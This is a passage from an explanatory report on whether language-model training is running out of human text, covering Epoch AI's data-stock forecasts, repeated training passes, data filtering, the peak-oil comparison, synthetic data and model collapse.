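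Villalobos and colleagues give two reasons for the later date. Other researchers had found in 2023 that carefully filtered web text can produce better models than curated collections of books and papers. Because web text is far more plentiful, this finding raised their estimate of the amount of good text about fivefold. Experiments had also shown that models can be trained on the same text several times without much loss, which added a further factor of 2 to 5. With smaller changes included, the effective stock rose from about 10 trillion tokens to about 300 trillion. If the amount of text used for training grows 2.4-fold a year, a thirtyfold increase in the stock delays the date by 3.9 years, almost exactly the gap between 2024 and 2028.

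The revision shows that the date is unreliable. Two findings about how to use existing text moved it by four years, and a third could move it again. But by the same arithmetic, each further gain must be very large to delay the date by much, and filtering in particular cannot yield more text than exists.

The researchers also did not forecast that progress would stop. In 2022 they asked some of their colleagues how likely it was that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040, and the combined estimate was about 20%. At the end of the 2024 version, they also wrote that they expected developers to get around the shortage. News reports tended to include the dates but leave out this expectation.

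In its August 2024 study of scaling to 2030, Epoch AI compared the whole indexed web, about 500 trillion tokens, with the largest known training set, 15 trillion. Under the compute-optimal rule, training on about thirty times as much text takes about 900 times the compute, or 8 × 10^28 FLOP. With compute growing fourfold a year, runs would reach that size in about five years. Epoch AI also concluded that electricity and chips would allow runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030. A compute-optimal run of that size needs some 800 trillion tokens, so on these estimates public text would limit training slightly before electricity or chips did.

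Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, estimates that training sets are growing a little faster, at 2.7-fold a year, and that the stock of public human text is between 10^14 and 10^15 tokens. On current trends, the largest runs could use it all before 2030, or sooner if developers train small models on a lot of text. Epoch AI expects compute to keep growing anyway, with models trained on images, video and model-written text. Google DeepMind commissioned the report, and Google benefits if investors believe that scaling will continue, but the forecast for text is no more optimistic than the one Epoch AI made without that sponsor.

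The report also notes that demand for text would grow more slowly if developers shifted compute toward reinforcement learning, which uses much less human text. Slower growth in compute would have a similar effect. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a page that collects the institute's findings, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest training run grew only that fast, its compute-optimal need for text would grow 1.6-fold a year and would not reach 300 trillion tokens until late 2030. Single runs have so far grown faster than the supply of chips, and they can keep doing so for a while, because one run occupies only about 2.5% of installed capacity by Epoch AI's estimate.

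### Text that owners withhold

All of these estimates count the text that exists, whether or not a developer may use it. Website owners can ask crawlers, the programs that copy pages in bulk, to stay away, or can refuse to serve them. Lawsuits could put other text out of reach, and some owners sell access. By the formula, the shortage would arrive about four months sooner if owners withdrew a quarter of the effective stock, and nine and a half months sooner if they withdrew half. The largest compute-optimal run would shrink more noticeably, to 56% of its former size in the first case and 25% in the second, because compute is proportional to the square of the amount of text. Blocking mainly affects new writing, since a developer that copied a site years ago still has the copy.

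In 2024 Epoch AI judged that copyright was unlikely to reduce the amount of text available for training by much. In the United States the dispute is over whether training on a published work counts as fair use, which requires no permission. Epoch AI argues that even if the courts side with copyright owners, an individual blogger would struggle to prove that a developer had trained on a particular post, and few would pay for a lawsuit. Large publishers can afford to sue, but they can also sell licences. By then OpenAI had made licensing agreements with Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and with *The Atlantic*, *TIME* and Vox Media.

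The argument about volume is persuasive, though it rests on reasoning about incentives rather than a count of blocked pages. It is less reassuring about quality, because the owners who can enforce their rights tend to be publishers of books and well-edited news, and Epoch AI concedes that restrictions may fall hardest on them. Losing a random quarter of the web would matter little, but losing a few thousand well-kept sites might hurt a model's knowledge of recent events while barely changing the token count.

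In mid-2024, PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out* described OpenAI and Google as racing to secure text. In the same report, Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author of the data-stock paper, compared the situation to a "literal gold rush" that uses up a finite natural resource. Sutskever called the internet a fossil fuel six months later.

### Books, paid writers and private messages

The obvious sources of more good text, scanned books and document collections, are small. Villalobos and colleagues compared ways of splitting text into tokens using a sample of 301 books, which averaged about 587,000 characters, or roughly 140,000 tokens. A million books like these would add about 0.14 trillion tokens, less than 1% of what Meta used for Llama 3. Scientific papers in the same comparison averaged about 15,500 tokens, so ten million of them would hold about 0.16 trillion. The 2022 estimate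 implies that digitized books, papers and public code together held somewhere around 3 to 4.5 trillion words.

A developer might still want small collections of text, because there can be shortages in particular subjects even when the total token count is large. Epoch AI gives the example of programming languages in which people have published little code, where models do worse. A few billion tokens on a thinly covered subject could be more useful than a trillion tokens of ordinary web prose. But such collections cannot keep up with the demand for training text, which more than doubles each year.

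Paying people to write enough new training text would be expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, or nearly 90 trillion tokens, and that their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars. Paying experts to write a small amount of specialized material may well be worthwhile, however.

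The amount of private text is much larger. The researchers estimated how much text is behind logins by extrapolating from individual platforms. Facebook has about 3 billion users, and the average user writes one post of 60 tokens and five comments of 26 tokens a month. Rounded generously, this comes to 10 trillion tokens a year, or 100 trillion over ten years. Facebook receives about 3.6% of web traffic, so if text is spread in proportion to traffic, all such platforms together hold about 3,000 trillion tokens. The same calculation from Reddit's figures gives only 140 trillion. Instagram and Twitter fall in between, and the geometric mean of the four is 760 trillion. These estimates should agree, but the highest is about twenty times the lowest, so the result is good to an order of magnitude at best, as the researchers acknowledge.

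The estimate for instant messages is 165 trillion tokens a year, based on the 100 billion messages that Meta's apps carried each day in 2020 and 4.5 tokens per message. But the average message in the source for that estimate had 5.66 words, which is about 7 tokens at 0.8 words per token, so the yearly total should be nearer 260 trillion. Email adds perhaps 600 trillion tokens a year if one message in ten is unique.

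Using all of this text would be difficult. People didn't expect anyone to train a model on their messages, and doing so would gravely violate their privacy and carry legal risk. Several rival companies hold the text, so no single training run is likely to have access to all of it. Much of it is also worse training material than a well-written web page. If a developer overcame every obstacle, the closed platforms and messaging apps would raise the total to about 3 quadrillion tokens and, Villalobos and colleagues estimate, delay the shortage by about a year and a half.

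Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?*, propose getting around the privacy problem by training models on people's phones, so that the data never leaves the device. They estimate that smartphones generated about 33 exabytes (33 billion billion bytes) over five years, which would far exceed every other figure in this area if all of it were text. However, the estimate assumes an average of 1 gigabyte per device, and most of the data on a phone is not text, so the paper is more useful as a proposal for where to train models than as a measurement of how much data they could learn from.

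### Images and video

Other kinds of data offer far more volume, but their value for a language model is hard to judge. Users upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or about a trillion seconds a year. Comparing this with text requires an estimate of how many tokens a second of video is worth. Villalobos and colleagues chose 30. One earlier study had measured the information content of an image at about three tokens, while image models use hundreds, and 30 is roughly halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale. They concluded that all online video might be worth on the order of a quadrillion text tokens, and ten years of photographs a few hundred trillion more.

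Epoch AI later counted each image and each second of video as 22 tokens. The internet has about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, so this adds about 400 trillion tokens, a little less than the text of the indexed web. The model Chameleon-34B encodes an image as 1,024 tokens, and at that rate the same images and video would come to almost fifty times as many tokens. A token count measures how much a model has to process, but for images it is a poor measure of how much there is to learn.

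The speech in videos is easier to measure in tokens, because developers can transcribe it into text. People speak at 100 to 160 words a minute, which Villalobos and colleagues treat as at most 4 or 5 tokens a second. Even if someone were talking during all 10 trillion seconds of video, the transcripts would hold at most 40 to 50 trillion tokens. That is about as much as the generous estimate for the usable part of Common Crawl, and the true figure must be much lower, since much video contains music, silence or repeated clips.

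People can also make new video more easily than new text. Manufacturers produced about 7 billion camera sensors in 2020. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that if every one recorded for a year, the result would be about a thousand times as much video as the web now holds. Little would happen in most of that footage.

Dean, the Google chief scientist who had rejected the data-shortage claim in the interview with Patel, reportedly questioned it again at a talk in late 2025. He said he did not quite buy that developers were running out of pretraining data, because Google trained its Gemini models on only a portion of the available video. He added that his colleagues spent a lot of time choosing the right data, partly because the web now contains text written by weaker models, which can make a new model worse.

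Dean is in a position to know what Google trains on, and his answer counts against reading (b) if "data" means everything a model can learn from. However, he gave no figure for the portion, and Google owns YouTube, so other laboratories may have access to much less video. Unused video also does not show that unused text remains. Video can replace text only to the extent that training on it improves a model's language and reasoning. The early evidence on this is limited but not discouraging. Villalobos and colleagues cite 2023 experiments in which training on an even mix of text and another kind of data helped somewhat with both. But Epoch AI notes that models are still worse than people at answering questions about pictures, even when the questions are simpler than those in the text benchmarks. It expects developers to use much more video in the next few years but is unsure whether they will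 go further.

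## Whether text gets used up like a fossil fuel

A training run leaves its text unchanged, so later runs can use the same text again. Sutskever's comparison of the internet to a fossil fuel fails in this respect, because burning fuel destroys it.

In other respects the comparison is good. People built up the web over decades and add to it slowly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth at only 3% a year. Developers also took the best material first, as oil companies did, starting with books, scientific papers and selected websites before they had to filter bulk crawls.

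The differences between text and oil matter more for the forecast. Burning a barrel of oil leaves less for everyone else, but any number of developers can train on the same page, and past training runs don't reduce the text available for later ones. Text runs short only for a training run so large that one pass over all of it is not enough. The developer can then train on the text again, so how soon a shortage matters depends on how much a model learns from repeated passes.

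### What another pass is worth

Before 2023 most developers of large models made a single pass over their training text. Meta trained Galactica for 4.25 passes, and the model improved throughout, but Meta had no run on new text to compare it with. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues made that comparison in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens and for as many as 1,500 passes. The text came from C4, a public collection of cleaned web pages. They always repeated the whole dataset, shuffled it after each pass, and measured the loss on text not used in training.

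One group of experiments kept model size and total training tokens fixed and varied only how many of those tokens were new. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion different tokens. In a similar test with a smaller model, scores on 19 language tasks did not differ significantly for up to about four passes over the data.

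They fitted a formula for the amount of new text that would have the same effect as the repeated text:

D′ = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

Here U is the number of tokens in the original text, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant, which they estimated at about 15. When R is small, each extra pass counts for almost as much as new text. As R grows, the exponential term shrinks to zero and D′ approaches 16 × U, so under this formula repetition can't make the text count for more than about sixteen times its original size. The last column of the table shows how long each gain over a single pass would delay a shortage if training sets keep growing 2.4-fold a year.

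| Passes | Equivalent amount of new text | Delay in the shortage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 times the dataset | 0.8 years |
| 4 | 3.7 times | 1.5 years |
| 16 | 10.5 times | 2.7 years |
| 40 | 14.9 times | 3.1 years |
| No limit | 16 times | 3.2 years |

Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that returns from repeating text fall off very fast after about 16 passes. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarizes their results as showing no further gain after 40.

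Later work supports the estimate for the first few passes. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated runs with measured results for one pass over different amounts of text, so their values do not depend on a fitted formula. A second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 times as much as the same amount of new text. When they trained models of different sizes for four passes over the same billion tokens, the repeated tokens were worth 0.81 times as much as new ones for the smallest model and 0.59 times for the largest. Four passes were therefore equivalent to one pass over 3.4 times as much text for the smallest model and 2.8 times as much for the largest. Villalobos and colleagues had allowed a factor of 2 to 5 for repetition, which looks reasonable given these results. But Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 80 times as many different tokens as the largest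 dataset in the 2023 experiments, so applying any of this to the leading models is an extrapolation.

### When rereading does harm

After many passes over the same text, a model starts to memorize its wording and gets worse at predicting unseen text, which is called overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in some runs, including models trained for 44 passes. They left it out of their 2023 formula because they expected that stronger safeguards against memorizing could prevent it. As a result, an extra pass can never make a model worse under the formula.

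Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put the harm into the formula. They trained hundreds of models on between 50 million and 6 billion tokens and found that repetition adds a penalty to the loss. In its simplest form the penalty is

P × R × N / U

where N is the number of parameters and P is a fitted constant. A larger model or a smaller dataset makes overfitting worse. For 500 million tokens and a budget of 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the 2023 formula recommends a model with 950 million parameters and 7 passes, while a fuller version of the new one recommends 2.2 billion parameters and only 3 passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models and compared their perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. It was 19.3 for the first and 17.7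 for the second.

The best number of passes also depends on whether the amount of text grows with the model. Chai and Xiong found that, with a fixed amount of text, the best number fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. It barely changed when they gave larger models proportionally more text. A laboratory that has run out of new text should therefore expect to make fewer passes as its models grow.

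At some point, additional compute stops helping. With a billion tokens, Chai and Xiong predicted the lowest loss at 297 million parameters and 5.6 passes, and any further compute raised the loss, however they divided it between parameters and passes. If the same proportions held for 100 trillion tokens, about the middle of the range for usable text on the indexed web, the loss would stop falling at roughly 30 trillion parameters and 10^29 FLOP. This estimate is only a rough guide because it extrapolates five orders of magnitude beyond their experiments. But it is close to the largest run that Epoch AI expects electricity and chips to allow by 2030, so rereading the same text might let pretraining continue until about the point where hardware limits it.

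The ceiling also depends on how developers train. Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly toward zero at each step, which makes memorizing harder. Lovelace and colleagues raised it from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 and reduced the overfitting penalty by about 70%. Kim and colleagues, who trained on 200 million tokens with no limit on compute, found that their largest models did best at 3.2. With weight decay tuned for each size, the loss kept falling as models grew to 1.4 billion parameters, 140 times the size the compute-optimal rule allows for that much text.

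Kim and colleagues also trained ensembles, which are groups of models that learn from the same text with different random starting points and average their predictions. They estimated that a very large ensemble of 300-million-parameter models would reach a loss of 3.27, while a single model could get no lower than 3.43 however large it became. Extrapolating to unlimited compute, they calculated that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to match large ensembles of large models, though no real run would achieve that full gain. Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but a single 300-million-parameter model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's gain.

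In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) tested the same ideas at stated compute budgets on 100 million tokens. With the recipe of Lovelace and colleagues, the loss reached a minimum of 3.35 at about 10^19 FLOP and then rose. Baron and colleagues adjusted weight decay and the learning rate for each scale and added ensembles. Their loss was 3.27 with the same compute and just under 3.20 with ten times as much, and it did not rise. The gain from the tenfold increase was small, but it shows that the point where more compute stops helping depends partly on the training recipe.

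### Diffusion models and a contest with fixed text

Some researchers have tried changing what the model does with each page. During training, a program hides a random share of the tokens in a passage, and a diffusion language model learns to restore them from the words on both sides, rather than to predict the next token. The hidden tokens differ on every pass, so the same passage provides a new exercise each time. However, such models can need up to 16 times as much compute as an ordinary model to reach the same loss in a single pass through the data.

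In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues trained 100 diffusion models and 100 ordinary ones on datasets of 25 to 100 million tokens. For the diffusion models, repeated text remained almost as good as new text for up to 100 passes, and the constant R* was about 500 instead of 15. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), Ni, Liu and colleagues trained a diffusion model with a billion parameters on a billion tokens for 480 passes. It scored about 56% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likely continuation of an everyday scene, and about 33% on MMLU. Guessing gives 25% on both. Ni, Liu and colleagues estimated that diffusion models get more than three times as much out of each token as ordinary models do.

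Most of this advantage arose because both teams trained their ordinary models with the customary weight decay of 0.1, which is far too low for repeated text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on 100 million tokens with models of 257 million parameters. At the customary setting the diffusion model did better, with a loss of 3.60 against 3.88. With strong weight decay the losses fell to 3.48 and 3.42, and the diffusion model's advantage disappeared. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) traces the benefit mainly to the random hiding of tokens and finds that ordinary models can match it with dropout and weight decay. When Xu and colleagues added a training task with partly hidden text to well-tuned ordinary models, the gain was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much text.

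Dean suggested making a hundred passes over the world's text with dropout. These results show he was right that random noise in training lets a model benefit from more passes. But the best settings Kim and colleagues found for ordinary models used only 8 to 16 passes, and the experiments that reached a hundred or more used tiny datasets and diffusion models.

A programming contest called Slowrun now pursues the same goal. According to *q0* (2026), entrants get 100 million tokens of FineWeb, with no limit on time or compute, and the lowest loss wins. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) describes the NanoGPT speedrun, in which entrants instead compete to train a small model to a target loss in the least time. In March 2026, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported that an ensemble of models with 1.8 billion parameters each, 18 billion in all, did as well when trained on Slowrun's 100 million tokens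 as a standard model trained on a billion. Several of Baron's co-authors work at Q Labs.

The tenfold figure depends on which models are used for comparison. The reference models reach a loss of 4.73 when trained on 100 million tokens and 3.05 when trained on a billion. But the older recipe that Baron and colleagues set out to beat already reached 3.35 on 100 million FineWeb tokens, and the reference models need about 400 million tokens to match that. If the two sets of losses are comparable, a factor of about four comes from the weakness of the reference models, and the newer methods account for the remaining factor of 2.5.

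The compute required is a bigger obstacle. The winning ensemble had 180 parameters for every token of text, while the compute-optimal rule gives one parameter for every 20 tokens. Applying the same proportion to Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10^29 FLOP for one pass, more than Epoch AI's estimate of the largest run possible in 2030. Methods like this suit subjects where little good text exists and compute is plentiful by comparison. In a mathematics example from Kim and colleagues, an ensemble trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens outperformed a model trained in the usual way on all 73 billion.

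### Filtering as better extraction

Filtering resembles better extraction because it gets more useful material out of a known deposit. FineWeb's 18.5 trillion tokens are a small part of the crawl they were filtered from. Throwing away the rest can help because a model uses as much compute on a bad token as on a good one and learns less from it. The developer can replace bad pages with new good ones while good text is plentiful, but has to repeat good pages once it is scarce. Filtering then helps only as long as rereading a good page teaches the model more than reading a bad one for the first time.

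Muennighoff and colleagues tested this trade. They started with 178 billion tokens, kept the quarter that a model trained on Wikipedia predicted best, and trained on it for nearly two passes to reach 84 billion tokens. The resulting model scored higher on benchmarks than one trained on unfiltered text. Filtering helped more on a noisier dataset. Ni and colleagues also found that quality helped when they trained models for 96 passes on a billion tokens of low, medium or high quality. Benchmark scores rose substantially with quality for both ordinary and diffusion models.

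Deduplication, which removes copied text, has less consistent benefits. Muennighoff and colleagues removed every passage that shared 100 characters with another, then made four passes over the remaining 21 billion tokens. Benchmark scores did not improve. Removing copies is still useful because it lets the developer control how often the model sees each page. A few passes over a whole dataset do little harm, but Muennighoff and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which repeating just 0.1% of the data 100 times significantly degraded the model. Chai and Xiong likewise found that concentrating the repeats on fewer passages raised the loss, even when the total number of tokens stayed the same.

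Filtering has a limit that better drilling does not, because the less text a filter keeps, the more often the model must train on it. If a filter keeps a quarter of the text, the developer needs four passes to restore the original volume, and repeating text up to about four times works nearly as well as using new text. A stricter filter requires more passes, and the model learns much less from each extra one. Developers can instead add other material, such as computer code, which Muennighoff and colleagues found could make up half of the tokens without lowering scores on language tasks. They can also have a model rewrite poor pages instead of discarding them, which is a form of synthetic data.

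### What happened to "peak oil"

Sutskever's phrase recalls "peak oil". In 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, predicted that American oil production would peak by about 1970. He estimated how much oil the country would ever produce, 150 billion barrels in his more conservative case, and assumed that output would fall along a mirror image of its rise, so the peak would come when half of that total had been produced.

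American oil output did peak in 1970, and the timing made Hubbert famous. But IEEE Spectrum's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalypic Thinking* notes that the peak was nearly 20% higher than he had predicted, and that by 2000 the country was producing 2.3 times as much as his curve implied. World output also did not peak when he said it would. Shale drilling later reversed the American decline. The blog post *peak oil never went away* (Economics from the Top Down, 2020) dates the reversal to 2008 and notes that Hubbert expected output in 2020 to be a fifth of its 1970 level, when it was 20% above that level. *M. King Hubbert, “Peak Oil,” and U.S. Energy Policy* attributes his pessimism mainly to his failure to foresee new drilling technology and exploration in hostile environments. He had treated the amount of recoverable oil as fixed by geology, when it also depended on the methods available.

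Forecasts about text, including Sutskever's claim that the peak had already come, have the same weakness. It showed when Villalobos and colleagues moved their forecast date by four years.

The lesson applies only partly to text, because demand for text grows much faster. According to Reason's *Peak Oil* (2017), the American record from 1970 was 9.6 million barrels a day, and the official projection for 2018 was 9.9 million. Shale drilling only had to restore output to its level of almost fifty years earlier. The supply of text has to keep up with training sets that more than double every year, so even the tenfold gain claimed for Slowrun would delay the shortage by less than three years. Hubbert was also right for a long time about the methods he knew, since output fell for nearly four decades before new methods reversed the decline. Sutskever's prediction about pretraining "as we know it"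 could be right in the same limited sense.

### How much people learn from little text

Sutskever said in the 2024 talk and earlier that people learn from far less data than neural networks do. If that is so, the size of the usable stock of text depends on the learner as well as on the web. A diffusion model trained by Ni and colleagues gives a rough measure of the gap. They trained it on a billion tokens, about as many as Shazeer thought a person sees, and repeated them 480 times. It answered only 56% of the HellaSwag questions correctly, while people get nearly all of them right.

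The comparison is unfair in some respects, because the model was small and people know what happens in everyday scenes mostly from living through them, not from reading. But the methods tested on fixed datasets cut the text needed by a factor of five or ten at best, while Llama 3 was trained on more than 15,000 times as much text as a person reads. Nobody has shown that a machine can close the rest of the gap, or that text alone would be enough to do it. If models could close even a hundredth of it, by learning 150 times as much from each token, they would learn as much from 15 trillion tokens as they now do from more than 2,000 trillion, which is several times the estimated text of the whole indexed web. Sutskever later made this difference in learning between people and models the center of his case for new research.

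## Synthetic data as a replacement for human text

Sutskever named synthetic data as a possible successor to pretraining and called working out what it means a big challenge. Part of the challenge is that a model trained only on a body of text can draw only on that text, its instructions, and the random numbers used to choose among likely tokens. It cannot report a measurement that nobody published. The exact version of this limit is the data-processing inequality from information theory, under which no processing of a dataset can increase the information it carries about the world.

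Synthetic text can still help because real models learn only part of what their training text contains, and presenting the same content differently may let them learn more. Some methods also add information from outside the text.

### Where the new information comes from

The simplest kind of synthetic data is rewritten human text. A developer gives a model a web page and asks it to restate the page, perhaps as clean prose or as questions with answers. The facts come from the page, and the model adds only wording, general knowledge and sometimes mistakes. Models seem to learn a subject better when they see it explained in many ways. They know linear algebra, which has been explained on the web in thousands of ways, much better than niche subjects such as quantum gravity. Rewriting gives niche subjects some of that variety.

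Ordinary pretraining teaches a model which tokens go together within one document. *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that first trains a model on the relations between documents, then uses it to write a large new corpus, and finally trains on the old and new text together. The new corpus adds no outside facts, but it brings out connections that ordinary pretraining makes little use of.

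In a second kind, called distillation, a strong model teaches a weaker one. The teacher can write text for the student or supply its probabilities for the next token. In the earlier example, ordinary training shows a model only that "mat" came after "The cat sat on the". A teacher also supplies the probabilities it gives to "floor", "sofa" and everything else, so the student learns more from each token and gains more from rereading. Google distils its smaller Gemini Flash models from larger ones, and its engineers report that each new Flash has matched or beaten the previous generation's larger Pro model.

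In distillation, the information comes from the teacher model, which may have been trained on far more text than the student. Distillation therefore transfers the best model's capabilities to other models, which helps a laboratory that is behind more than one that is ahead. The ensembles of Kim and colleagues are a partial exception, since a model trained to imitate eight models of its own size did better than it could alone. But those eight had been trained on the same text, so the gain came from extracting more from that text.

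Free generation starts from a prompt rather than a source page. A well-known example is TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a study of synthetic pretraining data, cites it as early evidence that small models can learn from generated text alone. The GPT models were much stronger than the models trained on their stories, so they could also pass on knowledge the smaller models lacked. When the strongest available model writes freely for its successor, the only new information comes from the prompts people write and their choice of which outputs to keep.

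Verified generation is different because a program checks the model's work. A proof checker can verify a proof, a set of tests can verify code, and the rules of a game determine whether the model won. On the podcast Latent Space, Google DeepMind researcher Yi Tay described this as a loop in which a model generates its own attempts, a reward verifies them, and the model trains on the results.

The new information comes from the checker. If a fraction p of attempts pass, keeping only those adds −log₂(p) bits for each one kept, which is 1 bit when half the attempts pass and about 10 bits when one in a thousand does. If no attempt passes, the developer has nothing to train on. Unlike rewriting existing pages, this method can produce proofs that no person has written. It needs a reliable checker, though, and no program can check a history essay the way it can check a proof. Laboratories also use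 such checks as scores in reinforcement learning.

### Model collapse

The best-known objection to synthetic data is that models degrade when each generation trains on the output of earlier ones. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues called this "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). In early collapse, a model loses the rare cases in the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

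They identify three sources of error that build up over the generations. Each dataset is a finite sample, so it may miss something by chance, and this alone is enough to cause collapse. The model may be unable to represent the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two humps. The training procedure also has its own biases.

Suppose people have written 1,000 sentences and exactly one is about a rare disease. A model that learns the frequencies exactly gives that sentence a probability of 0.1%. It then writes 1,000 sentences, and the next model trains on those alone. The chance that none of them is about the disease is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. In that case the second model's training data doesn't mention the disease, and no later model can recover that information. If the sentence does appear, it can still be lost in any later round. The table gives the approximate chance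 that a sentence is still present, by the number of copies in the human text.

| Copies in the 1,000 human sentences | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 27% | 16% |
| 2 | 86% | 46% | 29% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 96% | 82% |

The average number of copies across all outcomes stays at one. In the 16% of cases where the single sentence survives ten rounds, it therefore has about six copies on average, and the model overstates how common the disease is. With enough rounds, one sentence fills the dataset. Shumailov and colleagues show that each sentence's chance of doing so equals its share of the original data.

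The researchers also tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. Fine-tuning it on a set of Wikipedia articles reduced its perplexity from 115 to 34. They then gave the model each 64-token stretch of the articles, had it write the next 64 tokens, and fine-tuned a new copy on the output, repeating this for several generations. The perplexity of later models was worse by 20 to 28 points. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers penalized repetition, in case repeated phrases were the cause, the models got even worse.

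In a second version of the experiment, which has attracted less attention, the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original data into each generation's training set, and performance declined only slightly.

How quickly models collapse depends heavily on how they generate text. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation and so discards unlikely text by design. *ForTIFAI* (2025), a paper on preventing collapse, points out that even a perfect model would overproduce common text this way. Without that bias, random sampling error causes collapse only slowly when the samples are large. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) analysed simple distributions and concluded that forgetting takes a long time. For instance, if someone refits a bell curve to 1,000 new samples each round, its typical variance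 takes about 700 rounds to halve, whereas a laboratory releases perhaps a few generations of models a year.

### Keeping the human text

In the example with 1,000 sentences, collapse happens because each round's text replaces the text from the round before. If the developer keeps the human sentences and adds the new ones, the sentence about the disease never disappears. After nine rounds there are 10,000 sentences, and the disease sentence's share is at least 1 in 10,000.

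Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two designs. They trained a language model on TinyStories, sampled a new dataset of the same size from it, and trained a fresh model. In the "replace" design, the fresh model trained only on the newest dataset. In the "accumulate" design, it trained on the original stories and every synthetic set so far. The table shows the loss on held-out stories. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the most likely tokens, and a lower value makes the text more predictable.

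| Model | First model | Fourth model, replace | Fourth model, accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million parameters, temperature 1.0 | 1.82 | 2.39 | 1.74 |
| 9 million parameters, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 5.82 | 1.75 |
| 126 million parameters, temperature 1.0 | 1.71 | 2.23 | 1.59 |

Replacement harmed every model, most severely at the lower temperature, where the loss reached 9.85 by the tenth model. Uniform guessing among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8. Accumulation never raised the loss in the language experiments. The larger quantity of text does not explain the difference between replacement and accumulation, because a fourth 9-million-parameter model trained on an equally large set of purely synthetic stories still had a loss of 2.18.

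They explain the result with a simpler system, a series of linear models each fitted to data from earlier ones. The first model's error is

E₁ = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

where σ² is the noise in the data, d is the number of inputs and T is the number of examples added per round. When each round replaces the data, the error of the nth model is n × E₁ and grows without limit. When data accumulate, it is

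E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds 1.645 × E₁, however many rounds follow. The nth batch makes up only 1/n of the pool, so its noise adds only 1/n² to the squared error. By the tenth model the error is 10 times the first under replacement and 1.55 times under accumulation.

The formula rules out runaway decay but doesn't support replacing human text with synthetic data, because the first model, trained only on real data, is still the best in the series. The language models did improve when synthetic data was added to the real data, but one of the paper's side experiments suggests that this may have been because they trained for longer. On a fifth of the stories, a single pass gave a loss of 2.56. Adding three sets of synthetic stories lowered it to 2.28 in the fourth model. Three passes over the original stories lowered it further, to 1.99, with less text to process. The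 models were small and undertrained, so a stronger one might write more useful stories.

Another weakness of the experiment is that GPT models wrote its "real" text at a kindergarten reading level, so it had less variety to lose than web text does. When the same researchers trained image generators on photographs of faces, accumulation slowed the decline but did not stop it. The generated faces still varied by gender but rarely had glasses or accessories. An earlier study by other researchers had concluded that keeping a fixed set of real images only delays the damage, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues interpreted that study's results as showing that the error levelled off.

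Accumulation is closer to how developers work. Meta trained the first three versions of Llama on about 1.4, 2 and 15 trillion tokens, so its training sets grew instead of being replaced. Shumailov and colleagues see a "first mover advantage" for companies that crawled the web before chatbots became common, since the text they collected is free of chatbot output. Later crawls need filtering. Some AI companies make this easier by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, to their models' text, but many models' text has none.

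### Why the theories disagree

Research since 2024 has not settled on one answer, largely because groups define collapse differently and compare different alternatives. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves, for a simplified type of neural network, that mixing real and synthetic data generally hurts unless the synthetic share shrinks toward zero. It also finds that the harm is greater for larger models once the synthetic data differ significantly from the real data. Its test comparing mixed with purely real data fixes the total at 500 examples, so each synthetic example replaces a real one. The paper therefore contradicts Gerstgrasser and colleagues less directly than it appears to.

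That is the right comparison for a developer with plenty of unused human text, and it shows that such a developer should train on the human text. A developer that has used up the good text must instead choose between adding synthetic text and training again on what it already has. The result is little help in making that choice, which is the one that matters if Sutskever was right about the supply.

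*Position* (2025), a paper on the meaning of model collapse, also points out that error stays bounded when synthetic data accumulate alongside real data, even though the real share of the training set falls toward zero. The amount of real data that remains in the pool protects the model. Some readers had thought that collapse must happen if the real share falls to zero, but they had misread an earlier theorem, which showed only that collapse does not happen if real data keep a large enough fixed share.

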